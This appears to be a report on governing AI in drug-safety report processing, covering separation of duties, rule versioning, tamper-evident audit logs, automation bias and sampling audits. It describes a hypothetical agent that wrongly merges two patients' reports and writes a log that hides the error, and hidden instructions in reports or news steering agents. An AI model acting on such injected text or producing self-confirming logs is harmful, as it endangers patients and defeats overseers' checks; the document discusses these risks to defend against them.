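| Detection | The reports, including the original text | A finding, its uncertainty and the evidence for it | The team or supplier that builds the model | Can read reports and write findings, but can't change a report's status |
| Policy | The finding, plus facts such as how new the drug is | The action required or permitted | A senior drug-safety physician | Can change rules after testing and a second approval, but can't change findings |
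| Disposition | The permitted action | A changed record and a way to undo the change | The case-processing team | Can carry out permitted actions, but can't change rules |
| Audit | The source documents and copies of all findings, rules and actions | Errors, unexplained actions and measured error rates | The quality department | Can read everything, but can't change reports, findings or rules |

An organisation could choose other owners. The permissions matter more, because they limit how far a mistake can spread.

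Separation of duties is an old rule in accounting, where the clerk who requests a payment can't also approve it. NIST, the US standards agency, lists it in its catalogue of security controls, along with a control that protects audit records from alteration. The nearest published match to the four functions comes from computer security. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides the work between a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor.

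Nobody appears to have published the same division for pharmacovigilance. CIOMS mentions "segregation of duties", but only for the membership of the body that oversees an AI system. The case for separating report handling in this way is therefore an argument from accounting practice, audit-trail rules and a few designs that researchers have tested on hospital data. Nobody has measured how the separation affects drug safety.

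### The false merge with a single agent

Suppose a company gives the whole job to one AI agent. The agent reads each report, looks for earlier reports of the same case, decides what to do, updates the database and writes a note about what it did.

The first woman's report, which describes a transplant, is already in the database. When the report of the second woman's death arrives, the agent mistakes it for a follow-up on the first woman. It changes the first woman's outcome to death, updates the dates, closes the second report and logs that it received and merged a follow-up.

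The database now describes a nonexistent woman who had a transplant and then died. A reviewer who compares the log with the database will find that they match, because the agent wrote both. The first woman's original dates survive only in the database's change history, which nobody has a reason to open. A hidden instruction in the second report could have caused the same result, because it would have controlled both the agent's action and its explanation.

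The company could instruct the agent to be careful with merges. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, treats such instructions as fallible and recommends that companies show the instructions work across an agent's complete sequence of actions.

### The same report in a separated design

In the separated design, the system puts the second hospital's letter in a read-only archive before any model reads it. The duplicate model then compares the report with earlier ones. For one of them, it returns a score of 21, which means a probability of about 75% that the two reports describe the same woman. As evidence, it lists the matching drug, event, age and sex, and the close dates. The model has no permission to change either report.

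The finding goes to a rule, which is ordinary program code with a version number. Suppose duplicate rule 4.2 links reports automatically only if the probability that they are duplicates is at least 99%, and always sends a serious case to a person if the drug has fewer than 1,000 reports. The new drug has 400, so the rule only allows the system to mark the reports as "suspected duplicates". Both stay in the count while they wait for review.

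A reviewer opens the two letters. The letterheads, which the structured records omit, name different hospitals, and the letters describe different outcomes. The reviewer removes the mark and records that these are different patients.

The decision record for the pair would differ as follows:

| Field | Single agent | Separated design, automatic step | Separated design, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
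| Original text | Not attached to the log | Both letters, as received | Both letters, opened by the reviewer |
| Model version | Not recorded | Duplicate model 2.3 | Duplicate model 2.3 |
| Score and uncertainty | None | 21, about 75% likely to be one patient | Model's score kept; reviewer finds two patients |
| Rule version | None | Duplicate rule 4.2 | Duplicate rule 4.2 |
| Action | Reports merged, second one closed | Marked as suspected duplicates, both counted | Mark removed |
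| Who authorised it | The agent | Rule 4.2, approved by its named owner | The named reviewer |
| How to reverse it | Rebuild both cases from the change history | Remove the mark | Restore the mark |

Preventing this one merge would be enough to save the signal, because the flag for liver failure disappears only when all four errors occur.

Keeping both reports in the count can also introduce an error. If they had described the same woman, the drug's case count would have been one too high until the review.

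### A score is not a decision

Whether a 75% probability justifies a merge depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that two reports describe the same case, F the harm from a false merge and M the harm from leaving a true duplicate in the count. Merging does less expected harm than waiting if (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, which means:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

For two nausea reports about an old drug with thousands of other reports, a false merge and a missed duplicate may do about equal harm. Merging then makes sense if the probability that the reports are duplicates is above 50%, which corresponds to a score of about 20. For a cluster of eight liver failures, suppose a false merge does 20 times as much harm as a missed duplicate. The probability would then have to exceed 95%, a score of about 23. The two women's score of 21 would justify a merge in the first situation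 but not in the second.

The people who build the model can estimate p, but they have no special knowledge of F and M. Those depend on how much a lost case matters to patients and how much time reviewers have, so someone responsible for patient safety should set them. The model has to pass on the score and the evidence, because if it passes on only the word "duplicate", the rule has to treat every pair with that label the same.

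The rule also depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. The Swedish triage models gave scores close to 0 or 1 even when they were wrong. A rule can't compensate for that unless somebody first measures how often each score is correct.

### Changing a rule without retraining

After discovering the false merge, the company will want to treat new drugs more cautiously. If the policy is separate, the company can change one rule without changing the model. With the single agent, it has to rewrite the instructions or retrain the agent, and either could change how the agent codes or prioritises other reports.

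It can also test the new rule on old findings. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, illustrates this with an agent that answers audit questions about patients' records. The agent states its confidence in each answer, and a policy either accepts the answer or sends it to a person. Because the policy is applied after the agent has finished, it doesn't affect the answers, so a team can compare several policies on one set of stored results without running the agent again.

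Such a replay is only approximate for duplicate detection, because each merge changes the record that the software compares with later reports. A different rule in January would therefore have changed some scores by June. For an exact comparison, a team has to rerun the reports in the order they arrived.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for a system that coordinates hospital care. Staff test each rule change against stored cases to see which actions it would newly allow and which it would newly block. The new rule then runs in "shadow mode", where its decisions have no effect, before it applies to real work. Each rule has an owner, a version number and a way to return to the previous version.

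Written rules also force an organisation to make choices that it might otherwise leave vague, such as when to stop checking every output by hand. Bryant (2026), who works for the software vendor ArisGlobal, thinks in *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?* that the CIOMS report could be read as accepting 12 consecutive months of dependable results, but notes that nobody has formalised this. Until a regulator does, the company has to choose the number itself, and a versioned rule would show who chose it and when.

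Exceptions need the same treatment. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, requires a reason, an approver and an expiry date for each exception. If a manager lowered the merging threshold to handle a surge of vaccine reports, an expiry date would stop the lower threshold from becoming permanent, and the decision records would identify every merge that depended on it.

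Kumar and Jha (2026) argue in *The Missing Layer* that developers of AI agents have no shared method for writing such rules. In their hypothetical example, an assistant at a financial firm summarises a news item that contains a hidden instruction to recommend a money transfer. They propose a rule that lets news inform a summary but not produce recommendations to the user. A safety department could adopt a similar rule that lets text from a reporter inform a finding but not set a report's status. Hidden text could then no longer close a report directly, but it could still mislead the model into giving a false score. Kumar and Jha's evidence comes from a prototype for agents that move data between databases.

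### Permission to act

Staff can undo some actions in seconds but cannot undo others at all. They can easily unlink two reports, but if nobody contacts a doctor for follow-up, the doctor may no longer have the patient's notes a year later. A wrong report sent to a regulator is also hard to undo, because other databases may copy it before the correction arrives.

Software that acts on a report therefore needs narrower permissions than software that reads it. In ClinGuard, a language model drafts an action, such as a referral to a nursing home. A separate rule-based checker examines whether the action is within scope, complete and permitted by policy, whether evidence supports each claim, and who is responsible. The checker then approves the action, returns it for revision, or blocks it and passes it to a person. Only a connector with the minimum necessary permissions can carry out an approved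 action, and high-risk medical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

ClinGuard also changes how much the system may do alone. At level 0 it only drafts, at level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 it may complete certain low-risk administrative tasks. If near misses or delays increase, the system automatically drops to a lower level.

A drug-safety department could let software raise a report's priority automatically, but require a person's approval to lower a priority, merge a serious case or close a report.

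### Control of the log

If an agent writes its own log, the log can be wrong in the same way as the action. In the separated design, each component sends its output to a log that no component can edit, and the quality department controls access to that log.

ClinGuard protects its log with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

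Wu and colleagues point out that this makes tampering detectable but not impossible. Someone with high-level access could cut off the end of the log, or replace both the log and the software that checks it. ClinGuard's design therefore requires storage that nobody can overwrite, a read-only copy for the people who oversee the system, and regular publication of the latest hash to an outside party. Even a perfectly protected log can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, and would preserve the single agent's false note about a follow-up.

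*VITAL* recommends that companies decide what the log will record before a system goes into use, and include overrides, edits, rejected recommendations and outputs that staff abandoned. These show where people disagree with the software. IntuitionLabs' *Pharmacovigilance AI governance architecture compliance*, a vendor's article, recommends linking each decision to its source data, the model version, the output and the human review.

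Recording every finding isn't always possible. Software that checks VigiBase for duplicates can't log a decision for every pair of reports it rules out, because the reports form hundreds of trillions of pairs. To find out why the software missed a duplicate, an auditor has to run the same version again on the same reports, so the organisation needs to have kept both.

### Governance and traceability in the CIOMS report

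CIOMS offers the most detailed advice on who should be responsible for AI in pharmacovigilance. Its main tool is a grid with a column for each of five phases in a system's life: requirements, development, sign-off before deployment, close monitoring just after deployment, and routine use. The rows are seven principles, such as transparency and human oversight. In each cell, the organisation using the grid records what it has done or where to find the relevant procedures, logs, performance figures or names.

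A governance body with members from different departments names an accountable person for each phase. At sign-off, a pharmacovigilance expert typically becomes accountable for the system's results. The body reviews the system at set intervals and should have the means to disable it. Once the system is in routine use, the process owner can take over, but the body may need to step in again if a serious risk appears. Any change to the system must receive the same scrutiny as the original.

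CIOMS wants organisations to record the source code, model architecture, training and test data, and test results for every version in use, along with the versions of outside components such as pre-trained models. With these records, a company could find the version that scored the two women's reports and run it again. But if the company rented the model and the supplier has since withdrawn it, only the stored score and evidence would remain.

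The traceability advice is mostly about versions of a system, so a complete grid would show who approved the duplicate-detection model and how well it performed in tests. To explain why the system treated these two women as one patient, the company would also need a decision record for their individual reports, showing the score, the rule and the action for that pair.

CIOMS recommends keeping governance independent of the business case for the AI system, so that decisions are unbiased. But it also recommends putting the project's managers or sponsors on the governance body, to secure enough resources, and suggests that the software vendor might have a seat. These people have useful knowledge, but they have an interest in the system's success. A company that follows this advice should keep them out of the audit function. *VITAL* gives quality and governance staff the power to approve the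 testing plan, the remaining risk and the rules for when to test again.

### False findings and shared models

A correct rule still produces a wrong action if the finding is false because, as *R-BED* puts it, "The rules check a record, not the world". When the Portuguese patient's liver failure is coded as a raised liver enzyme, a triage rule may correctly send the report to the slow queue. The decision record then shows the model version, rule version and action, and nothing in it looks irregular.

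*FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It describes a system that lets researchers question a hospital database in ordinary language. AI agents write the database queries, a separate rule-based layer allows or blocks each query, and another layer records every step. The rule-based layer blocked all 20 harmful requests in the test, such as one to delete the table of patients.

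Twenty requests are too few to show that the layer is reliable, as Moeller-Grell and colleagues acknowledge, and several were easy for a fixed rule to recognise. The system's accuracy on legitimate questions is more relevant. It answered 84–94% correctly, depending on the database, but on real data from an English hospital trust it was right for only half of the 30 questions about a single drug. The rule layer blocked forbidden queries but couldn't check whether permitted ones returned the right patients. Moeller-Grell and colleagues conclude that the gap in reliability comes from a system's architecture, not the model's ability, but these wrong answers suggest that ability still matters.

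ClinGuard's tests have a similar limit. Wu and colleagues introduced five kinds of fault into proposed actions, such as an invented policy number or out-of-date patient information. The checker caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in de-identified hospital records. The researchers derived the faults from the checker's own rules, so the results show that those rules work as designed, but not how often the checker would catch mistakes nobody had anticipated. Wu and colleagues say that a test of this is still needed.

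Storing the source, the finding and the action separately makes a false finding easier to discover later, because an auditor can compare them. This helps only if the auditor goes back to the source. An auditor who checks only whether the rule matched the score will approve the Portuguese report.

Steps can also lack independence when different teams own them but the same language model performs them. If one model extracts the events, assigns the priority and later checks a sample of its own work for the quality department, it could overlook a phrase such as "liver has given up" all three times. The same applies if one supplier provides every component.

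The policy function is the easiest to protect, since it can be ordinary code with no language model. Both ClinGuard and FastOMOP use fixed rules for this reason. ClinGuard makes an exception for unstructured text, where a model may help interpret a term, but a low-confidence result can't lead to approval. To catch a checker that no longer rejects anything, ClinGuard also raises an alarm if approvals reach 100% without a recent change in the rules. For detection and audit, an organisation needs different models or, better, people who read some of the original documents.

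### Delay, cost and rigid rules

Checking and logging appear to add little processing time. In ClinGuard's tests, the median complete transaction took 24–28 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. The measured checking and logging steps took about a tenth of a second, less than 1% of the total. These tests ran on one workstation with at most 32 simulated users, so they don't predict the speed of a busy national database.

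Staff time is the larger burden. If a rule sent 5% of the FDA's roughly 8,000 new reports a day to a person and each took ten minutes, the agency would need about nine full-time reviewers. Reports would also have to wait for review, which can delay a signal as much as a wrong priority can.

Two of the tests suggest that this could become serious, because a system that never approves anything leaves all the work to people. None of ClinGuard's test transactions reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, insurance details and contact names. *Can Semantic Geometry Teach an AI Judgement?* (2026) tested a system that separates finding the relevant policies, interpreting them and deciding what to do. In a synthetic test, it found every policy that mattered while reducing the median number of policy checks by 97.7%, yet it passed every proposed action to a higher authority.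 Because the steps were separate, the researchers could see that finding the policies wasn't the problem.

Safety reports would be difficult for such systems because many fields are blank. A rule requiring the patient's age before any action would block about 40% of FAERS reports, including some of the most urgent.

An organisation can reduce the work of keeping these functions separate by requiring strict separation only where a mistake could hide a case. Merging two death reports needs a second approval, but correcting the spelling of a drug's name hardly does. CIOMS likewise recommends matching controls to risk. But risk isn't always visible in advance. A spelling correction could move a report to the wrong drug, so even changes with lighter controls need a decision record and occasional checks.

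Fixed rules can also miss harms that nobody foresaw. A rule that sends reports of liver failure to a specialist won't catch a new syndrome that doctors describe as weakness and odd dreams. A machine-learning model might detect that these reports resemble one another, even though it has no examples of the syndrome either. The policy should therefore have a default for findings that fit no rule, and the safest is to send them to a person. This default works only if the model flags the reports as unusual. If it codes the syndrome as ordinary fatigue, an ordinary rule applies, and only an audit of reports that raised no alarm could find it.

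### What regulators require

The organisation that uses the AI remains responsible for it. CIOMS says accountability rests with whoever owns and operates the system, and that an AI system can't be accountable. A contractor may carry out the oversight, but under the organisation's supervision. Under drug law, if software wrongly marks a case as non-serious and the company misses the 15-day deadline, the company has broken the reporting rule, whoever supplied the software.

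In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA jointly published ten principles for AI that cover evidence from every phase of a drug's life, including after approval (EMA, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, 2026). Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists the first four as human-centred design, a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards and a clear context of use. *FDA and EMA provide guiding principles for AI in drug development* (Bleifer, 2026) describes the document as "not formal industry guidance", though one that indicates what later guidance may contain. The principles are too general to settle whether software that finds duplicate reports may also merge them.

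EMA had already addressed pharmacovigilance more directly. In the 2023 draft of its reflection paper on AI, it called on companies to monitor closely any AI that classifies adverse event reports or rates their severity, according to Mondaq's *EMA publishes first draft of reflection paper on the use of AI*. EMA adopted the final paper in 2024. LexBlog's *EMA adopts reflection paper on the use of artificial intelligence AI* (2024) reports that companies will need mechanisms to ensure that their AI is transparent and validated, from drug discovery to pharmacovigilance. Monitoring and validation could reveal that a duplicate-detection model makes too many false merges, but a company can do both while one system still identifies duplicates, merges them and keeps the log.

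The EU AI Act's stronger requirements for high-risk systems include human oversight and automatic logging. Most AI used during a medicine's life cycle falls outside that class, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). IntuitionLabs says that use in pharmacovigilance doesn't by itself make a system high-risk, because the duties depend on factors such as its intended purpose and whether a company provides it or only uses it. A company therefore has to assess each tool and can't assume that the Act's logging rules apply.

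In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1997, is closer to the audit function. It requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when operators create, change or delete electronic records, and changes must not obscure earlier entries. Under this rule, the single agent could not lawfully erase the first woman's dates. The rule protects a record's history, but it doesn't require a separate policy or require a second party to approve a merge.

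Inspections may close some of the gap. CIOMS expects inspectors to increasingly examine AI documentation, performance figures and governance. It suggests that companies in the EU declare their AI components in the pharmacovigilance system master file, the document that describes how a company monitors the safety of its medicines. An inspector could use that entry to ask which components can change a report and who approves the change.

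Guidance is most limited for AI agents. *VITAL* compared existing regulations and standards and found a lack of practical guidance on agents, including on when a system counts as one for validation. It concludes that the existing regulations need more detail, not that agents necessarily need separate ones. For now, a company could probably meet the published expectations with the single agent that merged the two women's reports, as long as it validated the agent, monitored its performance, preserved the change history and named someone accountable.

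## Checking what the pipeline missed: human review, sampling and test reports

In the invented case, two of the eight reports of liver failure are in the low-priority pile because the triage classifier scored them below its threshold. Their decision records look correct because the rule was applied correctly to those scores. To find the mistake, someone has to read the reports themselves, and the pile contains 85,600 of them.

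### Three forms of human oversight

CIOMS distinguishes three forms of oversight, which it takes from the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, for example by accepting or rejecting each suggested merge.
- With a human on the loop, the system works by itself, while people help to design it and monitor how it performs.
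- A human in command decides whether, when and how the organisation uses the system, and can overrule it.

If a process has nobody in or on the loop, CIOMS wants a risk assessment to justify it.

These labels are hard to apply. Niklas Norén, head of research at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre and a member of the CIOMS working group, discusses them in *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, an episode of the centre's podcast Drug Safety Matters. He isn't sure whether regular reviews of vigiMatch put a human on the loop or in command. He compares a human on the loop to someone supervising a self-driving car, but finds it hard to say what the equivalent would be in pharmacovigilance.

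The person in the car can see the road, whereas someone monitoring a triage classifier mostly sees totals. Readers can therefore tell little from the label about whether anyone would find the two reports. They would learn more from knowing which reports a person opens and whether that person sees the software's answer first.

### The risk matrix

CIOMS reproduces an FDA matrix for judging how risky a model is. A team first writes down the question the model helps to answer and how the team will use the output. It then separately rates model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The risk rises with either one.

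The examples below come from the invented pipeline.

| | Low influence: a person also weighs other evidence | High influence: the model's output decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor consequence** | Suggesting a standard wording for the reporter's occupation | Entering the occupation automatically |
| **Severe consequence** | Suggesting to a reviewer that two reports of liver failure match | Merging the two reports automatically |

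Having a reviewer check the model's suggestions before reports are merged reduces the model's influence only if the reviewer weighs other evidence. If the reviewer accepts every suggestion, the same reports are merged as would be without a reviewer.

The matrix also omits how easily someone would notice an error, although CIOMS lists detectability as something a risk assessment should consider. If the classifier wrongly flags a nausea report as urgent, a reviewer corrects it within days, but if it misfiles a report of liver failure, nobody may ever open it. A team using the matrix should probably give hard-to-notice errors a higher rating.

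### Why reviewing flagged reports can't reveal misses

In the triage example, reviewers read the 14,400 flagged reports and confirm that 4,900 are urgent, which gives the classifier a precision of 34%. They would get the same figure whether the unread reports included 100 urgent ones or 4,900, but the classifier's recall would be 98% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Developers usually try to measure recall before launch, using a test set with known answers. Because a random selection of reports contains few urgent ones, developers often add more urgent ones to the set. CIOMS warns that such enriched test sets can mislead, and refers readers to *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) for a fuller discussion.

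Adding extra urgent reports to a test set makes precision look too high. The classifier in the example has a precision of 34% when 5% of reports are urgent, but about 91% on a test set in which half are. Recall can also look too high if developers find the extra reports by an easy method such as keyword search. A search for "liver failure" would add the hospital note to the test set but not the daughter's email, which is harder to classify.

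In Drug Safety Matters' *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*, Norén recommends that organisations run a pilot on their own data. He expects many to be disappointed by systems that do worse than promised. But a pilot measures recall only if someone also reads reports the software did not flag.

### Automation bias

Even when a person checks every report, the software's answer can influence the check. People tend to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it, which is known as automation bias.

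*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
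|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong. These figures don't transfer directly to drug safety. Few companies would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. Rating a mammogram also takes more judgement than checking a safety record, where a reviewer who has doubts can look for the words "liver failure" in the original letter.

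Other medical studies found the same tendency. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In a chest X-ray study described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable, so a warning on the screen may have little effect.

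The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises the experiment closest to checking pre-filled fields, a randomised study of 2,784 people who labelled data with AI assistance. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Safety software can easily make correcting a suggestion take more effort than accepting it. A reviewer might be able to confirm "not serious" with one click, but have to write a justification to change it, which would also start a 15-day deadline.

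There is also evidence that automation bias is weaker in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Drug-safety staff have good reason to check carefully, so they may do better than the participants in many experiments. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise alone isn't enough protection.

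There is little evidence from pharmacovigilance itself. CIOMS notes that the field has little experience of testing people and AI together. On Drug Safety Matters, Norén recalls, without giving figures, a duplicate detector that flagged huge numbers of false matches. Reviewers got tired or bored and missed real duplicates, so the detector and reviewers together were not sensitive, even though the detector alone was.

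A conference abstract, *Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Full Text Review for Safety Evidence Identification* (2026), reports a sensitivity of 98.77% for an AI system that screens articles for safety evidence. But the researchers compared the system's recommendations with the final decisions of reviewers who could see those recommendations and the reasons for them. If the reviewers had accepted every recommendation, right or wrong, the sensitivity would have been 100%. The result shows how often reviewers agreed with the software, so it isn't an independent test of accuracy.

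A better test is to record the reviewer's own judgement before showing them the software's answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the first human decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting how often people change a correct answer to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the same measure, which separates automation bias from ordinary human error. Reviewing cases this way takes longer, so a safety department would probably do it only for a sample.

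Improving the software can weaken the human check. CIOMS points to the "low prevalence effect", meaning that people are more likely to miss something when it is very rare. A reviewer who keeps looking when every tenth record has an error may stop when only one in a thousand does.

As a possible remedy, the software could withhold its answer when it is unsure, so that a person has to decide. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. In drug safety, a false negative can be a missed liver failure, so a company should count missed cases separately before adopting this approach.

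### Reading a random sample of the pile

Somebody has to read reports that raised no alarm, and the simplest way to choose them is at random. If 100 of the 85,600 low-priority reports are urgent, the chance that a random sample of *n* reports contains at least one of them is approximately:

1 − (1 − 100/85,600)ⁿ

With a sample of 1,000 reports, the chance is about 69%. Raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of about 2,560 reports. At ten minutes per report, one person would need about 11 weeks to read them.

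The larger sample contains three urgent reports on average. If reviewers find exactly three, the best estimate is that the pile holds 100 urgent reports, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 290. The classifier's recall is then probably between 94% and 99.6%, and a recall of 90% is very unlikely.

A sample with no urgent reports is harder to interpret. If a sample of 1,000 contains none, the pile could still hold about 250 urgent reports. CIOMS allows organisations to reduce their checks as they gain confidence in a system. But a company that cut its sample to 250 reports would find no urgent ones about three times in four, and could mistake this for evidence that the classifier was working well.

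A random sample is much worse at finding the two reports of liver failure. The chance that 2,560 reports include either of them is:

1 − (1 − 2,560/85,600)² ≈ 6%

To have a 95% chance of including at least one, reviewers would have to read about 66,500 reports, more than three-quarters of the pile. Random audits estimate the average miss rate well but will rarely find a small new cluster.

These calculations also assume that readers recognise every urgent report they open. In the test by Bergman and colleagues, experienced assessors missed about a quarter of the serious reports. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one urgent report in the larger sample falls from 95% to about 89%, and the chance of finding one of the liver failures falls to between 4% and 5%. Readers who expect only minor complaints could miss even more.

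### Sampling where a miss would do most harm

Reviewers can achieve more in the same reading time if they concentrate on new drugs and rare, severe events. Suppose 3,000 of the low-priority reports concern new drugs. If reviewers draw half of their 2,560 reports from this group and half from the rest, their chance of reading at least one of the two liver failures rises from 6% to about 67%. Finding one would be enough, because the fifth case restores the liver failure flag.

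Reviewers can still estimate the total number of missed reports from this sample if they weight the results. They read 1,280 of the 3,000 new-drug reports and 1,280 of the other 82,600, so each urgent report they find represents about 2.3 in the first group and about 65 in the second. Each one found among the older drugs therefore adds about 65 to the estimate, which makes the overall miss rate less certain than it would be with a simple random sample.

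Reviewers could also read the reports that scored just below the threshold. They would probably find the hospital note but not the daughter's email, which scored far too low.

Any weighting depends on someone's idea of where the danger is. This scheme would give less attention to a new reaction to an old drug, or to a report filed under the wrong drug. Reviewers can catch such surprises only by also sampling the lower-weighted reports, so that part of the sample shouldn't shrink to nothing.

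### Planted test reports

An organisation can also write fictional reports and send them through the pipeline. Because it knows how each one should be handled, it can measure the pipeline's recall for a particular harm without waiting for real patients to suffer it. If it submits 59 varied reports of liver failure and the pipeline handles all of them correctly, it can be 95% confident that the pipeline misses fewer than 5% of reports like these.

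The test covers the whole route, so timestamps would show where a planted report stopped. For example, an email written as if from a patient's daughter might pass extraction and coding, then sit in the wrong queue for three weeks. Varying one detail at a time, such as the language, the layout or the patient's age, can reveal which reports the software handles badly. Reports with hidden instructions would test its resistance to prompt injection.

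CIOMS proposes a similar but narrower measure to combat automation bias, giving staff simulated false positives in a training environment. These would show whether staff reject false alarms, but a test for missed harm also needs records from which the software has left something out.

Planted reports are dangerous if they enter the real counts. Five invented reports of liver failure could be enough to create a false signal for a new drug. If a company sent them to a regulator, other databases might copy them. Duplicate detection could also merge a planted report with a real one and remove a real patient's case from the counts.

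The safest way to run test reports is in a separate copy of the pipeline that can't write to the real database or send anything out. But staff know that work in a test system isn't real, so this mainly tests the software. To test people as well, an organisation has to put some planted reports in the live queues. It also needs a list of them that neither the models nor the reviewers can see, and a block that stops them before screening and submission.

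Planted reports can test only for harms that somebody thought of. If a language model writes the reports, they may also be clearer and more complete than real emails, which would make the pipeline look better than it is. Staff who see only the failed tests might start to ignore the software's good suggestions. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* cites research showing that people can lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it performs better than humans. Staff should therefore also see how often the software was right.

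### Replaying past signals

Planted reports show what happens to single cases, but not whether the pipeline would recognise a signal in time. To test that, an organisation can take the original documents behind a signal it found in the past, feed them to the current pipeline in the order they arrived, and note when the pipeline would have flagged the drug–event pair.

Suppose staff who processed the reports by hand flagged kidney injury with an older drug on 4 March, and the pipeline flags it on 29 April in the replay. The pipeline has added 56 days. If the drug injured two patients a month, about four more people would have been harmed in that time. A replay can also show that the pipeline is faster.

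CIOMS also considers past signals a more relevant test than side effects already on labels. A replay of past signals must use only the data available at the time, including the background counts. This is difficult with a language model trained on later articles about the drug, since it may recognise the reaction from those articles. CIOMS notes that human reviewers have the same problem, because experts can't forget signals they already know.

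A replay also leaves out every signal the old process missed, so it can't show whether the new pipeline would find those. Many organisations have only a few well-documented signals to replay, and they may have kept the coded records but not the original letters. A replay from coded records skips extraction and coding, so it would not reveal a liver failure miscoded as a raised enzyme.

### A second method and the original documents

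CIOMS suggests running an independent model in parallel with the main one. If both models search all the reports, comparing their results gives an estimate of what the main model missed.

Suppose a simple program searches all 100,000 reports for words such as "died", "transplant" and "liver failure". Reviewers read the matches and confirm 4,000 urgent reports, of which the classifier had flagged 3,920, or 98%. If the two methods miss reports independently of each other, the classifier has found about 98% of all urgent reports. It flagged 4,900 urgent reports, so the total is about 4,900 ÷ 0.98, or 5,000. The word search has therefore recovered 80 of the roughly 100 reports the classifier misfiled, and about 20 remain undetected.

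The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes the two methods miss reports independently. The daughter's email, for example, contains none of the search words and also got a very low score from the classifier. If many urgent reports are hard for both methods to detect, the true number of missed reports is higher than estimated. Two language models trained on similar text are more likely to make the same mistakes than a language model and a word search.

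The second method also shouldn't have access to the first one's answer, because AI systems, like people, can defer to findings they are given. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, gave AI agents false findings about medical images and found that their tendency to defer depended on the claimed source.

Neither model can correct a mistake in the text that both receive. If the translation dropped a word, someone has to compare the record with the original letter. This check is most reliable when the checker codes the letter before seeing the record, because a checker who starts from the record may overlook what it leaves out.

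Checking reports against the original letters is slow for a whole database but manageable for a chosen group. At ten minutes each, a reviewer could check 30 reports coded as a raised liver enzyme in five hours, and would find the Portuguese patient with liver failure. Opening both letters for every merged pair of serious cases with the drug would show that the two women are different patients. But this check can't recover a letter that never reached the archive.

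### After an update or a change in reporting

A good test result may not hold after the system changes. Ball and Dal Pan argue that every retrained algorithm needs a new formal validation, and that people and software together should do at least as well as people did alone. CIOMS recommends keeping a set of inputs with known correct outputs, testing the system on them each time it changes, and having people do extra checks on whatever changed.

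This works for changes that the organisation knows about, but a supplier may change a rented model without notice. Norén suggests on Drug Safety Matters that organisations use a frozen version for critical work. Some language models also give different answers to the same input, so an organisation should run the test set more than once and record how often the result changes.

Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain have described how developers can plan changes to software that is itself a medical device. The developer specifies each intended change, how it will be tested, and its likely benefits and risks. CIOMS thinks the same principles might apply to pharmacovigilance.

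Performance can also fall when the model stays the same but the reports change, which specialists call data drift. A new reporting form, a television programme or reports in an unfamiliar language could cause it. The launch of AEMS may have caused data drift for companies that use FDA data.

An organisation can watch for drift by tracking simple figures, such as the share of reports the classifier flags, which is 14.4% in the triage example. If that share fell to 12% in a month, the classifier might be missing urgent reports, or people might be reporting more minor complaints. Reviewers would have to read a new sample to find out which. These figures are also too coarse to reveal a few misfiled reports, since eight would change the flagged share by less than 0.01 percentage points.

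The organisation should decide beforehand what it will do when a check fails. For example, CIOMS suggests that if a model starts to miss serious cases, people should review everything it labels non-serious until they understand the problem. With a backlog of 85,600 reports, that review would take one person about eight years. A smaller organisation would have to begin with new drugs and severe events, and might do better to switch the model off. It can do so quickly only if it still has staff who can process reports without the model.

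### Measures tied to harm

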